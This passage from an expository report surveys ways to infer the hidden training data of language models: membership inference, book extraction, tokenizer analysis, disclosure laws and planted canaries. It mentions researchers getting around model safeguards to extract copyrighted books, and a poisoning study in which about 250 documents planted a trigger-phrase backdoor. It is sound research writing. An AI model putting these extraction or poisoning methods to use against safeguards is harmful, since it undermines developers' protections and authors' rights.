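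*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a membership test can appear to work when it is only detecting a difference in dates. In WikiMIA, a standard benchmark, the members are Wikipedia passages from before 2023 and the non-members are later passages. On this benchmark, Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 for the Pythia models. Maini and colleagues then replaced the older passages with Wikipedia passages of similar age that the Pythia developers had held out of training. Neither group now contained any training text, so a valid test would have scored 0.5. Min-K% still scored 0.7, so it had been detecting the difference in dates. When Maini and colleagues compared training passages with held-out passages from the same period, its AUC was close to 0.5.

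Niu and colleagues do not explain how WikiMIA-25 separates members from non-members. The labels very likely come from dates, as in the original WikiMIA, because the developers' lists of training data are secret. If so, some of the 42% reflects how well the method can tell older topics from newer ones.

Results on another benchmark, MIMIR, support this suspicion. MIMIR uses the Pile, a public corpus that comes with a held-out portion, so dates should matter much less. On four Pythia models, WPMIA's average AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, while the ordinary loss scored between 0.72 and 0.74. WPMIA's score also varied widely by type of text. It was at least 0.87 on computer code, but only 0.53 to 0.57 on general web pages and 0.55 to 0.56 on posts from the forum Hacker News. The method is therefore only slightly better than guessing on web pages and forum posts, the kinds of text that people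 usually blame for a model's behavior.

Some researchers try to avoid the date problem by comparing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection. One team used scientific papers from the months on either side of February 2023. Zhang and colleagues accept that this reduces the difference between the groups, but they point out that a developer may have collected its scientific papers a year before it finished collecting everything else. In that case, none of the papers assumed to be in the training data would be there. They also object that the approach doesn't test older texts, which a model is most likely to have memorized because people have had time to copy them.

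### What the strongest tests achieve

These methods may do badly only because they lack reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They drew the training data at random from C4, a public collection of web text, so members and non-members differed only by chance. They could then run LiRA with 128 reference models for each model they tested, which no outsider could do for a commercial model.

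For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the test's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It was 0.553 for the model with 1 billion parameters. Repeating the data made the test more effective. For a model with 140 million parameters, ten passes instead of one raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Developers do repeat some text, as the Olmo 3 team did with its best-scoring pages, and an evaluator has a better chance of detecting that text.

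For many texts that were in the training data, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and changing the random seed could reverse the verdict. This makes the "bad" model seem more plausible, because an evaluator who sees only one model can't tell whether its response to a text is typical of models trained on the same data.

Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what weaker methods could achieve in the same setting. That casts doubt on one of WPMIA's best results, an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95 on the math problems in MIMIR. WPMIA uses no reference models, and the smallest model it was tested on has 160 million parameters, well within the range that Hayes and colleagues studied. The math problems that were in the training data probably differ in some other way from those that weren't.

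The limit may not hold for current commercial models, which are far larger than any of these. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to test when the amount of data stayed the same, but they found no steady trend when they increased the data along with model size, as developers normally do.

### Testing a whole collection at once

A signal too weak to classify one text can still be detected across many. Suppose members' losses average a tenth of a standard deviation lower than non-members'. That difference is almost useless for classifying a single text, with an AUC of about 0.53. But with 1,000 texts in each group, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

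Maini and colleagues use this idea in a test they call dataset inference. An author who suspects a developer of using their work would go through these steps with an evaluator:

1. The author supplies published texts, along with comparable texts that the developer can't have had, such as unpublished drafts.
2. The evaluator calculates 52 different membership scores for every text.
3. On one half of the texts, the evaluator fits a regression to find out which scores best separate the two groups.
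4. On the other half, the evaluator combines those scores and runs a statistical test of whether the published texts look more like members.

Maini and colleagues tried this on a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, using the 20 types of text in the Pile. The test detected the training text in all 20 and gave no false positives in the 20 cases where they compared two sets of held-out text. This is encouraging, but 20 cases are too few to show that errors are rare. A test with a false positive rate of 10% would produce no false positives in 20 cases about 12% of the time.

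The main difficulty is finding comparable texts, which must be private and so similar to the published ones that only membership in the training data could explain a difference in scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that drafts don't meet this standard, both because a finished article is usually better written than its drafts and because a published text, like the script of a famous film, leaves traces in what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and was just as likely to choose "Leo Osborne" as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict the published version much more easily, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. Comparing the book with a draft about Leo Osborne would therefore give a false positive.

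Dataset inference also requires the loss, so it doesn't work with black-box access. Maini and colleagues suggest that a court or another trusted party could obtain the loss from the developer. That may be realistic in a copyright case, but it doesn't much help a researcher who wants to know why a chatbot behaves oddly.

A newer method aims to control how many texts an evaluator wrongly identifies. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, start with a long list of suspected texts and try to select a shorter list in which, for example, at most 5% are non-members on average. They compare each suspected text with a set of known non-members:

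**p = (1 + number of known non-members with an equal or lower loss) ÷ (1 + number of known non-members)**

If the suspected text has a lower loss than all 99 known non-members, p is 0.01. When many texts are tested, a standard procedure for multiple tests sets how small p must be for a text to be selected. Liu, Zeng and colleagues set a target of 5% non-members among the selected texts for a Pythia model on WikiMIA, and the actual share was 4.94%. An earlier method with the same target had a share of 13.11%.

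The guarantee depends on the known non-members being similar to the non-members on the suspect list. On WikiMIA they are, because all of its non-members date from after 2023. In a real dispute, the suspect list might contain 20 years of newspaper articles, some of which the developer never used. If the evaluator compares these with articles from last month, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest is possible, the unused old articles may look like members, and the 5% limit no longer applies. The method also misses most members when the limit is strict. With a 10% limit on GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, it found fewer than 6% of the members.

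Someone can avoid these problems by picking a string at random from a set and planting it before the developer collects the data. The strings they didn't pick are then a fair comparison. This only works for text that someone prepared in advance.

### Getting the model to reproduce the text

If a model produces several hundred words of a novel from a prompt that doesn't contain them, it is very hard to explain this without supposing that it trained on those words. Zhang and colleagues consider this sounder evidence than ordinary membership inference, and they give a rough formula for the risk of error:

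**false positive rate ≈ (number of prompts tried) ÷ (number of plausible continuations)**

If a passage has 50 tokens, with only two equally plausible options for each, there are about 10^15 possible passages. An evaluator who tried a million prompts would have about a one in a billion chance of getting the right passage by luck. Real passages are often much longer, and good prose usually has more than two plausible options at each point.

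The formula assumes that the continuations are about equally likely, so it doesn't apply to predictable text. Any competent model can continue "1 2 3 4" or repeat a sentence from the prompt. A long match also doesn't identify which copy the model trained on. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that training on near-copies can be enough to produce a match. Extraction is therefore good evidence that the model trained on the words, but weaker evidence that it trained on a particular website or file.

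Commercial models can reproduce a surprising amount of text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model only the opening of a book and counted a passage only if it matched at least 100 words almost exactly. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage |
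|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The table's figures can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is a poor measure of how much of the book it had memorized. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting data, and none of the models could continue it. One control book is weak evidence by itself, but the passages the models reproduced are so long that coincidence is almost impossible.

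These are also unusually favorable cases. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized, but most of their attempts still recovered 10% of the book or less. A blog post that appeared once in the corpus would be much harder to extract. For one of their models, Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. They couldn't extract any of the 713 in practice, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

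Post-training can also hide what a model has memorized, which is another reason that failing to extract a text is only weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested GPT-4o on 81 copyrighted books. Before they fine-tuned it, the model never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After they fine-tuned it on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced long passages by other authors. In the most extreme case, passages of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. These passages can't have come from the fine-tuning data, which didn't include those books. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long passages, which suggests that fine-tuning on real books reactivates memorization from pretraining.

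An evaluator who looks only for exact matches can also miss memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) studied Meta's Llama 2 models. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the chance of an exact match was zero, but the chance of a version within five small edits was 86%.

Extraction sometimes gives clues about where the text came from. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched for their extracted passages in two large collections of web pages. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words weren't in either, while 80 of the 81 books were in known collections of pirated books. This suggests that the developers trained on whole books, not just on excerpts that people had posted online. The evidence is circumstantial, since the developers may have used web pages that neither web collection includes.

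### What a positive result leaves open

If an evaluator extracts 2,000 words of a story about a murderous computer from a model that threatens blackmail, the evaluator has shown, about as firmly as an outsider can, that the story was in the training data. This doesn't show that the story affects how the model acts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reproduce nearly all of *1984*, but that isn't evidence that it would help run a surveillance state.

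Evaluators also can't reliably judge a text's influence by how easily they can extract it from the model. Models memorize text word for word mainly when it appears many times in the training data, but a habit may come from thousands of different documents that each appear once. An evaluator might not be able to extract any of those documents, even if together they are the whole cause of the habit.

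Extraction also works best on famous texts, which are the least useful for explaining why models behave differently. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested three models from different companies and found that the share of each book they could extract was very similar across models, with a correlation of at least 0.90.

Maini and colleagues concluded that many membership inference tests detect whether a model is familiar with a topic or style, not whether it trained on a particular passage. In a copyright case, a positive result that reflects only familiarity would be a false positive. The same result may be more useful to someone studying behavior, since people who blame the training data usually suspect a theme rather than one document. But a test for familiarity can't measure how much text on that theme the developer used.

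## Estimating the overall makeup of undisclosed training data

People who blame a model's training data often mean that there was too much of something, such as computer code, text from one country or stories about hostile machines. Tests on single documents can't settle a claim like this, because a corpus that is 1% fiction and one that is 10% fiction may contain the same famous novels. The evaluator needs to know the mixture, which is the share of each kind of text in the corpus. Knowing the mixture could refute a claim that gets a share wrong, and it would help the evaluator assemble a realistic proxy corpus, an open body of text to study in place of the secret one. It wouldn't prove that a large share of one kind of text caused the model's behavior.

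### What a tokenizer reveals

A tokenizer splits text into tokens for the model. Developers usually build it before they train the model, using byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbors in a large sample of text, and merges the most common pair into a new token. It then repeats the count and merge, often 100,000 times or more. The merge list records these merges in order. Many developers publish it, partly because customers pay by the token and want to check their bills, as Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*.

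Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed that the order of the merges limits what the mixture can have been. Suppose a developer builds a tokenizer from English prose and computer code, and three pairs occur this often per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | In English | In code | If 40% is code | If 55% is code | If 70% is code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t, h | 30 | 10 | 22 | 19 | 16 |
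| semicolon, new line | 0 | 30 | 12 | 16.5 | 21 |
| i, n | 20 | 10 | 16 | 14.5 | 13 |

The published list begins with "th", followed by the semicolon and new line. If c is the share of code, the first merge requires 30(1 − c) + 10c to be at least 30c, so c is at most 60%. The second requires 30c to be at least 20(1 − c) + 10c, so c is at least 50%. Two merges have already narrowed the share of code to between 50% and 60%, and every later merge adds more limits of the same kind:

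**count of the merged pair, averaged over the mixture ≥ count of any other pair, averaged over the mixture**

Outsiders don't have the developer's text, so Hayase and colleagues count the pairs in public samples of each kind of text. These samples differ a little from the developer's text, and usually no mixture satisfies every limit, so they use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the mixture that violates the limits the least.

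The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. With ten languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. With five sources (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), the typical error was larger, about 1.3 points, because most of these sources are in English and use much the same words. The method also depends on having samples similar to the tokenizer's training data. When the tokenizers came from web text but the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia, the error for ten languages rose more than a hundredfold, to about 1.7 points, which is still accurate enough for many claims about languages.

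Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to published tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Estimated mixture | What was publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English | English web pages |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code | Text and code, no shares |
| GPT-4o | 39% non-English text | More multilingual than before |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English | Very little |
| Llama | 23% books, 11% English web pages | 4.5% books, 82% web pages |

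An evaluator could use these figures to challenge a claim that a model behaves oddly in Hindi because its developer used hardly any non-English text. Claims about themes are much harder to test this way. Stories about hostile machines contain nearly the same pairs of letters as other stories, so their share of the training data would barely affect the order of the merges.

### Why the tokenizer's data may not be the model's

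The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. The known figures for Llama describe the model's training data, but the estimate describes the text used to train the tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture with more books, which use a more standard vocabulary than the web. Tong and colleagues list Llama's pretraining data as the tokenizer's source. Both could be right if Meta drew on the same sources in different proportions, but a claim that the training data contained "too much" of something depends on those proportions.

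Part of the gap may also be error. The method estimated that books made up between 7% and 26% of every tokenizer's training data, including 15% for GPT-2, whose developers had collected web pages that Reddit users linked to. Those pages included some books, but the method may also have counted some of the other pages as books if they were better edited than the web pages in the public sample.

A developer can train a tokenizer on a different data mixture from the one used for the model. *TokEval* (2026) deliberately varied the tokenizers' training mixture while training language models on identical data with 46 tokenizer configurations. Developers also borrow tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they reflect OpenAI's choices, and only the last 27,744 provide evidence about Meta's. GPT-4 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, so the tokenizer doesn't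 reflect any change in OpenAI's data between the two. Since the tokenizer is normally trained first, it reveals nothing about what a developer added in midtraining or post-training.

Developers can also withhold the evidence by keeping the tokenizer closed, as Anthropic did with Claude 3. To let customers count tokens, a developer could release the vocabulary without the merge list, since *Train It and Forget It* (2025) shows that a model can run without the list.

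### Estimating single words and websites

*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tries to get finer detail from tokenizers than earlier work by estimating how common each token was in the undisclosed data. Byte-pair encoding gives lower ID numbers to tokens it creates earlier, which tend to be more common. The relationship between ID and frequency is similar even for tokenizers built from quite different text, such as English and Japanese, so the paper measures it on public text and applies it to the tokenizer under study.

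They tested the method on SmolLM, an open model whose developers published the training data. About 87% of the data was educational web pages, 11% came from a collection called Cosmopedia, and under 2% was Python code. Adding up the estimates for single tokens gave these shares with an average relative error of about 6%, compared with 9% for the method of Hayase and colleagues.

Looking up tokens such as "robot" in this way would not reliably measure how common a theme is in the training data. The estimate for a token uses only its ID, so two tokens with neighboring IDs get almost the same figure even if one was far more common. A count of "robot" would also include reviews of robot vacuum cleaners. At best, an evaluator might notice that a word has a surprisingly low ID and look for the reason.

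A suspected website is a more promising target. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, test whether a whole site was in the text behind a tokenizer. Common words become tokens whether or not the developer used the site. A rare string, such as the name of a product that only one forum discusses, probably becomes a token only if something pushes its count over the threshold. The test has three steps:

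1. Build 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers from random halves of a similar collection of websites.
2. Split the suspected site's text with the real tokenizer and measure how much of it falls on tokens that few of the comparison tokenizers have.
3. Compare this with the result from comparison tokenizers built without the site.

The researchers used 4,133 websites from C4, a public collection of web text, and built the target tokenizers from half of them. The AUC was 0.875 with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 0.75 with 80,000. With the larger vocabulary and a false positive rate of 1%, the test flagged 36.8% of the sites that were in the data. The merge order added almost nothing, because it reflects the whole corpus and one site is too small to change it much.

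These results are better than most membership tests achieve on single documents, but the conditions were favorable. The comparison tokenizers came from the same collection as the target and used the same procedure. An outsider studying a commercial tokenizer would have to guess the collection and the procedure, and a wrong guess could make the actual false positive rate much higher than 1%. A commercial corpus also draws on far more than 2,000 sites, so a single site would probably lift far fewer rare strings over the threshold.

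### Reading the mixture from the weights

An evaluator with weight access can look for the mixture in the model itself. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate what a developer used to fine-tune a model when both the base model and the fine-tuned version are public. Fine-tuning moves the parameters from one set of values to another, and each kind of text pulls them in a somewhat different direction. WARP works out which kinds of text would have pulled them the way they went:

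1. Blend the two models at 15 points between them, to stand in for the versions the developer saved during training and never released.
2. Collect labeled examples of each kind of text the developer might have used.
3. At each blend, calculate how training on each example would change the parameters, and score how far that change points toward the fine-tuned model.
4. Average the scores for each kind of text and convert them into shares that add up to 100%.

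The blends are simple weighted averages, with a rising from near 0 to near 1:

**blended model = (1 − a) × base model + a × fine-tuned model**

The conversion in step 4 can use a fixed formula, but it works better with a small neural network that has learned from other models the evaluator fine-tuned on known mixtures.

Huang and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between the true and estimated shares. If the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the estimates are 45%, 36% and 19%, the gaps are 5, 6 and 1 points, for an error of 0.04. They fine-tuned two small, old models, BERT and GPT-2, on 40 mixtures from each of four datasets:

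| Method | Error for BERT | Error for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Test single examples for membership and tally the results | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with the neural network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The blends worked better than the versions saved during training, which gave errors of 0.074 and 0.121 with the same kind of network. Huang and colleagues think this is because real training takes a noisier path. So an evaluator may lose little by not having the developer's saved versions.

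However, the averages make WARP look more dependable than it is. The simple tally had a lower error than WARP in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-2 and a dataset of ten topics, the best version of WARP had an error of 0.063, compared with 0.069 for guessing equal shares. The "kinds of text" were narrow categories within one dataset, such as news topics or review ratings, and the labeled examples came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning data. An evaluator studying a real assistant would rarely have labeled examples that match the training data so closely.

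Extending WARP to pretraining would require several things that outsiders don't have. The method needs a starting point, and pretraining starts from random parameters that developers seldom release. Even if an evaluator had them, a straight line from those parameters to the finished model's may poorly approximate months of training. The method's neural network must also be trained on example models. Huang and colleagues used 32 at a time, and 32 pretraining runs would cost $88 million if each cost as much as the largest Olmo 3 model's, although shorter runs might be enough. The evaluator would also need samples of every important kind of text in the corpus, including any that the developer licensed privately or generated with other models.

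Midtraining and post-training are more realistic targets because many developers of open models release versions from before and after these stages, but it isn't known whether the method works on them. Huang and colleagues ask whether a straight line can still represent training that has several stages with different objectives and uses dozens of kinds of text.

### What the law makes developers disclose

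The European Union's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and asks for:

- the amount of text, as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion
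- the latest date on which the company collected data
- the names of large public datasets
- the web domains that supplied the most text to the company's own crawlers (the top 10%, or fewer for small companies)
- whether the company used licensed data, data from its users or text generated by AI, and which models generated that text

The notice explicitly says that companies don't have to disclose the "exact mix and composition" of their sources. If the Allen Institute for AI filled in the form for Olmo 3, it would tick the middle range for text and name Common Crawl, but it could leave out that Common Crawl supplied 76% of the pretraining tokens. A model trained on a thousandth as much text would fall in the same range. Two companies could use the same sources in very different proportions and publish identical summaries, so evaluators can't use a summary to test a claim that the training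 data contained too much of something.

The completed form can help with some claims about whether particular text was in the training data. The latest collection date rules out text published afterward, unless the company kept adding new data, which the form also asks about. The section on AI-generated text could show that a model was trained on an older model's output, a possible source of shared habits. That section wouldn't have revealed the goblin references in OpenAI's training data, though, because it names the older models without describing what they wrote.

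The list of domains can confirm that a company used text from a site, but can't rule it out. Suppose an evaluator asks whether a model was trained on the Pravda network. If the network's sites are on the list, the company's crawlers collected a lot of text from them and the company used at least some of it. If they aren't, the sites may be among the other 90% of domains, or the text may have come through Common Crawl. The form treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so the company has to name it and describe in general terms how it selected pages, but doesn't have to list the sites inside it.

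The EU began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that breaks the rules on summaries faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. Even the AI Office won't check whether a company used a particular work, because the notice limits it to judging whether the summary is complete.

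California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, also requires public summaries. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), these high-level summaries may give a dataset's source and collection period, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. An evaluator would still have to find out what each dataset contained and how much of it the developer used.

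Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to block the law. A federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues, and on November 18, 2026, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision. The court had not ruled by November 28. California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

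## Planting randomized text before a model is trained

Outsiders can't limit the false positive rate of ordinary membership tests on a closed model. An evaluator can avoid this problem by planting text before the developer collects the training data. The evaluator picks one string at random from a large set, publishes it as a "canary" and keeps the rest private. Once the model is released, the evaluator can use the unpublished strings to measure how it responds to strings it never trained on.

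### Why a random draw limits false positives

Zhang and colleagues, who criticized ordinary membership tests, regard canaries as a sound alternative. In their example, a news site adds a random nine-digit number, such as 456-844-200, to each article it posts. To test whether a model trained on one of these articles, an evaluator could go through these steps:

1. Draw 9,999 other nine-digit numbers at random, which makes 10,000 candidates with the real one.
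2. Measure the model's loss on each candidate.
3. Rank the candidates from the lowest loss to the highest.
4. Conclude that the model trained on the real number if it ranks in the top 10.

The rate of false positives then has a simple limit:

**false positive rate ≤ k ÷ |X|**

Here |X| is the number of candidates and k is the lowest place in the ranking that still counts as a detection. With a top-10 rule and 10,000 candidates, the limit is 0.1%.

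To see why, suppose the model never trained on the published number. Then its ranking of the 10,000 candidates doesn't depend on which one the site published. The site drew its number at random, so the chance that this number is in the model's top 10 is 10 in 10,000. This is true of every model the developer could have trained without that number, so the evaluator doesn't need to know what was in the corpus or train a second model.

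The argument also covers the "bad" model, which gives one particular text a low loss by chance. A model may well do this for some nine-digit number, but it causes a false positive only if the site happened to draw that number. Zhang and colleagues work through this case and find that the false positive rate is still k/|X|.

The limit applies to one test with rules set in advance. An evaluator who tests 20 articles and reports only the best result could have a false positive rate of almost 2%. Evaluators should keep a dated copy of the page to show that the number was there before the developer trained the model.

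### What can break the guarantee

| What the test assumes | How it can fail | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| The number affects no other training text | Other sites copy the article with its number | False positive |
| The model answers from memory | Live search finds the page | False positive |
| The number stays in the corpus | Deduplication or filtering removes it | Missed detection |
| The evaluator can rank the candidates well | The model returns no token probabilities | Missed detection |

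If another site republished the article and the developer used that copy, an evaluator can still say that the model trained on the text, but can't conclude that the developer collected it from the original site. Zhang and colleagues suggest making the canary a meaningless string and hiding it in the page's code, where a crawler will collect it but people are unlikely to read or quote it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) put a passage in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that the crawler software behind Common Crawl collected it. A developer could still discard hidden text when cleaning the pages.

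Deduplication is a more common threat, because a model remembers a string best when it appears many times, and deduplication filters remove repeated text. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested several kinds of planted text against filters. A standard filter for exact repeats removed about half of the identical 100-token passages. Random strings of 10 characters were too short for it to detect, but a filter designed to find planted text caught them. Descriptions of an invented fact got past every filter, because each description was worded differently. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) takes a similar approach, planting slightly altered copies of a passage instead of exact ones.

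Evaluators can still test for canaries without token probabilities. The proof doesn't depend on loss, so they can use any score that ranks the candidates, including how often a chatbot picks each one when asked to choose. A cruder score detects fewer canaries, but it doesn't raise the false positive rate.

### How many copies a model needs

The guarantee is of little use if the model hasn't memorized the canary. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, looked for hashes that had ended up in training data without anyone planting them. A hash is a random-looking string of letters and digits that a program computes from a file. They tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and could count how often each hash appeared because most of BLOOM's training data is public. They considered a hash detected if BLOOM's loss on it was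 at least two standard deviations below its average loss on random strings of the same length.

Detection was reliable for hashes that appeared more than about 90 times. Longer hashes were much easier to detect. The loss on one 128-character hash that appeared only 12 times was 10 standard deviations below the average, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 appearances for strong detection. The average loss on a long random string varies less from one string to the next, so an unusually low value is easier to notice.

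Meeus and colleagues had much more trouble. They borrowed an idea from mapmakers, who used to add fictitious streets to catch anyone copying their maps. They inserted computer-written passages into public-domain books and added the books to the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They held back other passages, written in the same way, for comparison. The model was trained on each book twice, so a passage with 1,000 copies appeared about 2,000 times during training.

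Cui and colleagues invented a dish called Heritage Pie and drew its country, meat, vegetable and fruit at random from lists, getting Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. They had a model write documents about the dish and trained small models on these documents mixed with ordinary text. They then compared each small model's loss on the planted facts with its loss on 1,000 alternatives, such as a Heritage Pie from France.

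| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Planted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Wang and Jia | 176 billion | 366 billion | Hashes | Reliable above about 90 appearances |
| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 3 trillion | 50 tokens, 100 copies | AUC 0.52 |
| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 3 trillion | 100 tokens, 100 copies | AUC 0.64 |
| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 3 trillion | 100 tokens, 1,000 copies | AUC 0.75 |
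| Cui and colleagues | 160 million | 100 million | Documents about one dish | Significant with 256 documents |

Part of the difference probably comes from the amount of training text per parameter. CroissantLLM trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter and BLOOM on about 2. When Wei, Wang and Jia trained their own models, the planted strings became harder to detect with more data and easier to detect with a larger model. Placement may matter too. Meeus and colleagues put all the copies of a passage in one book, and Wei, Wang and Jia noticed that two hashes were hard to detect despite appearing many times, because their appearances were concentrated in single documents.

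Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, randomly assigned each planted text to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Memorization depended on how common a text was relative to the whole corpus, so a password that appeared once was easier to recover from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion. Models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training, and an outsider can't control when a text appears.

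These results make it hard to say how much text an evaluator would have to plant to affect a current commercial model. If only relative frequency mattered, an evaluator would need about 15 million documents, rather than the 256 about Heritage Pie, in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. That is very likely far too high, because larger models remember more from the same number of copies. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Because the required amount is uncertain, failing to detect a canary is weak evidence that the developer didn't use the page containing it.

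A publisher can also plant a signal, called a watermark, in ordinary sentences. Wei, Wang and Jia replaced letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, choosing the replacements at random for each word. Readers can't see the change, but the tokenizer splits the words differently. This worked about as well as a 20-character random string, though it became weaker when several publishers did the same thing. Another kind of watermark uses a secret random key to favor certain words over others. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. But 5% of a pretraining corpus like Olmo 3's is nearly 300 billion tokens.

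Recent methods need less access to the model, but their evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments, where a dataset makes up a much larger share of the training data than in pretraining. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) detects watermarked fine-tuning data from a model's answers alone, even after further training on other text. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) adds a proven limit on the false positive rate and tests its method on four base models. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) requires token probabilities and tests whether a model gives a group of canaries a higher average probability than matched controls. Its false positive rate is reliable only if the controls are effectively random alternatives to the canaries, which is easiest to ensure by drawing both from the same set.

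### From memory to behavior

A canary can help show that a text was in the training data, but memorizing a nine-digit number doesn't change how a model behaves. To study behavior, an evaluator could randomize the content of what they publish. Heritage Pie partly does this, because the random choice affects what a model says when asked where the dish comes from. Cui and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, they could detect the planted facts by asking such questions, without using token probabilities.

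The same design could test opinions. Suppose an evaluator invents 40 board games and flips a coin for each one. If it lands heads, the evaluator's web pages describe the game as relaxing, and if tails, as frustrating. After a new model comes out, the evaluator turns off search and asks which word fits each game better. If the pages had no influence, each answer has a 50% chance of matching the coin, even if the model calls every game relaxing. At least 28 of the 40 answers would match by luck only about 0.8% of the time. The size of the effect is a simple difference:

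**effect of the description = (share of "relaxing" answers for games described as relaxing) − (share of "relaxing" answers for games described as frustrating)**

This is a responsibility claim about a commercial model, and the evaluator can test it without retraining anything. The claim compares the effects of publishing each description, so it includes the influence of any reviews or jokes the pages inspired. Copying by other sites is no longer an error, because it is one of the ways publishing the description affected the model.

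This method is harder to apply to a general tendency such as blackmail. An evaluator could flip a coin to decide whether to publish stories about treacherous AI or loyal AI, but with only one coin flip and one model, any result could be luck. The evaluator would have to tie the behavior to many separate names. For example, they could invent 20 pairs of AI assistants and flip a coin for each pair to choose which assistant betrays its users in the published stories. After the model is trained, they would tell it that it is one of these assistants, put it in a test scenario, and check whether it misbehaves more often under the names of the assistants that betrayed users in the stories.

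Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of this kind on a commercial model. A positive result would show that stories about an AI can change how a commercial model acts when it goes by that AI's name. It wouldn't show that existing science fiction explains how the model acts under its own name, because nobody randomized whether those stories were published.

### The invented eye disease

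The closest real case is an experiment that planted text without randomizing it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her colleagues made up an eye condition called bixonimania and, in early 2024, published two blog posts and two scientific preprints about it. By April 2024, Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

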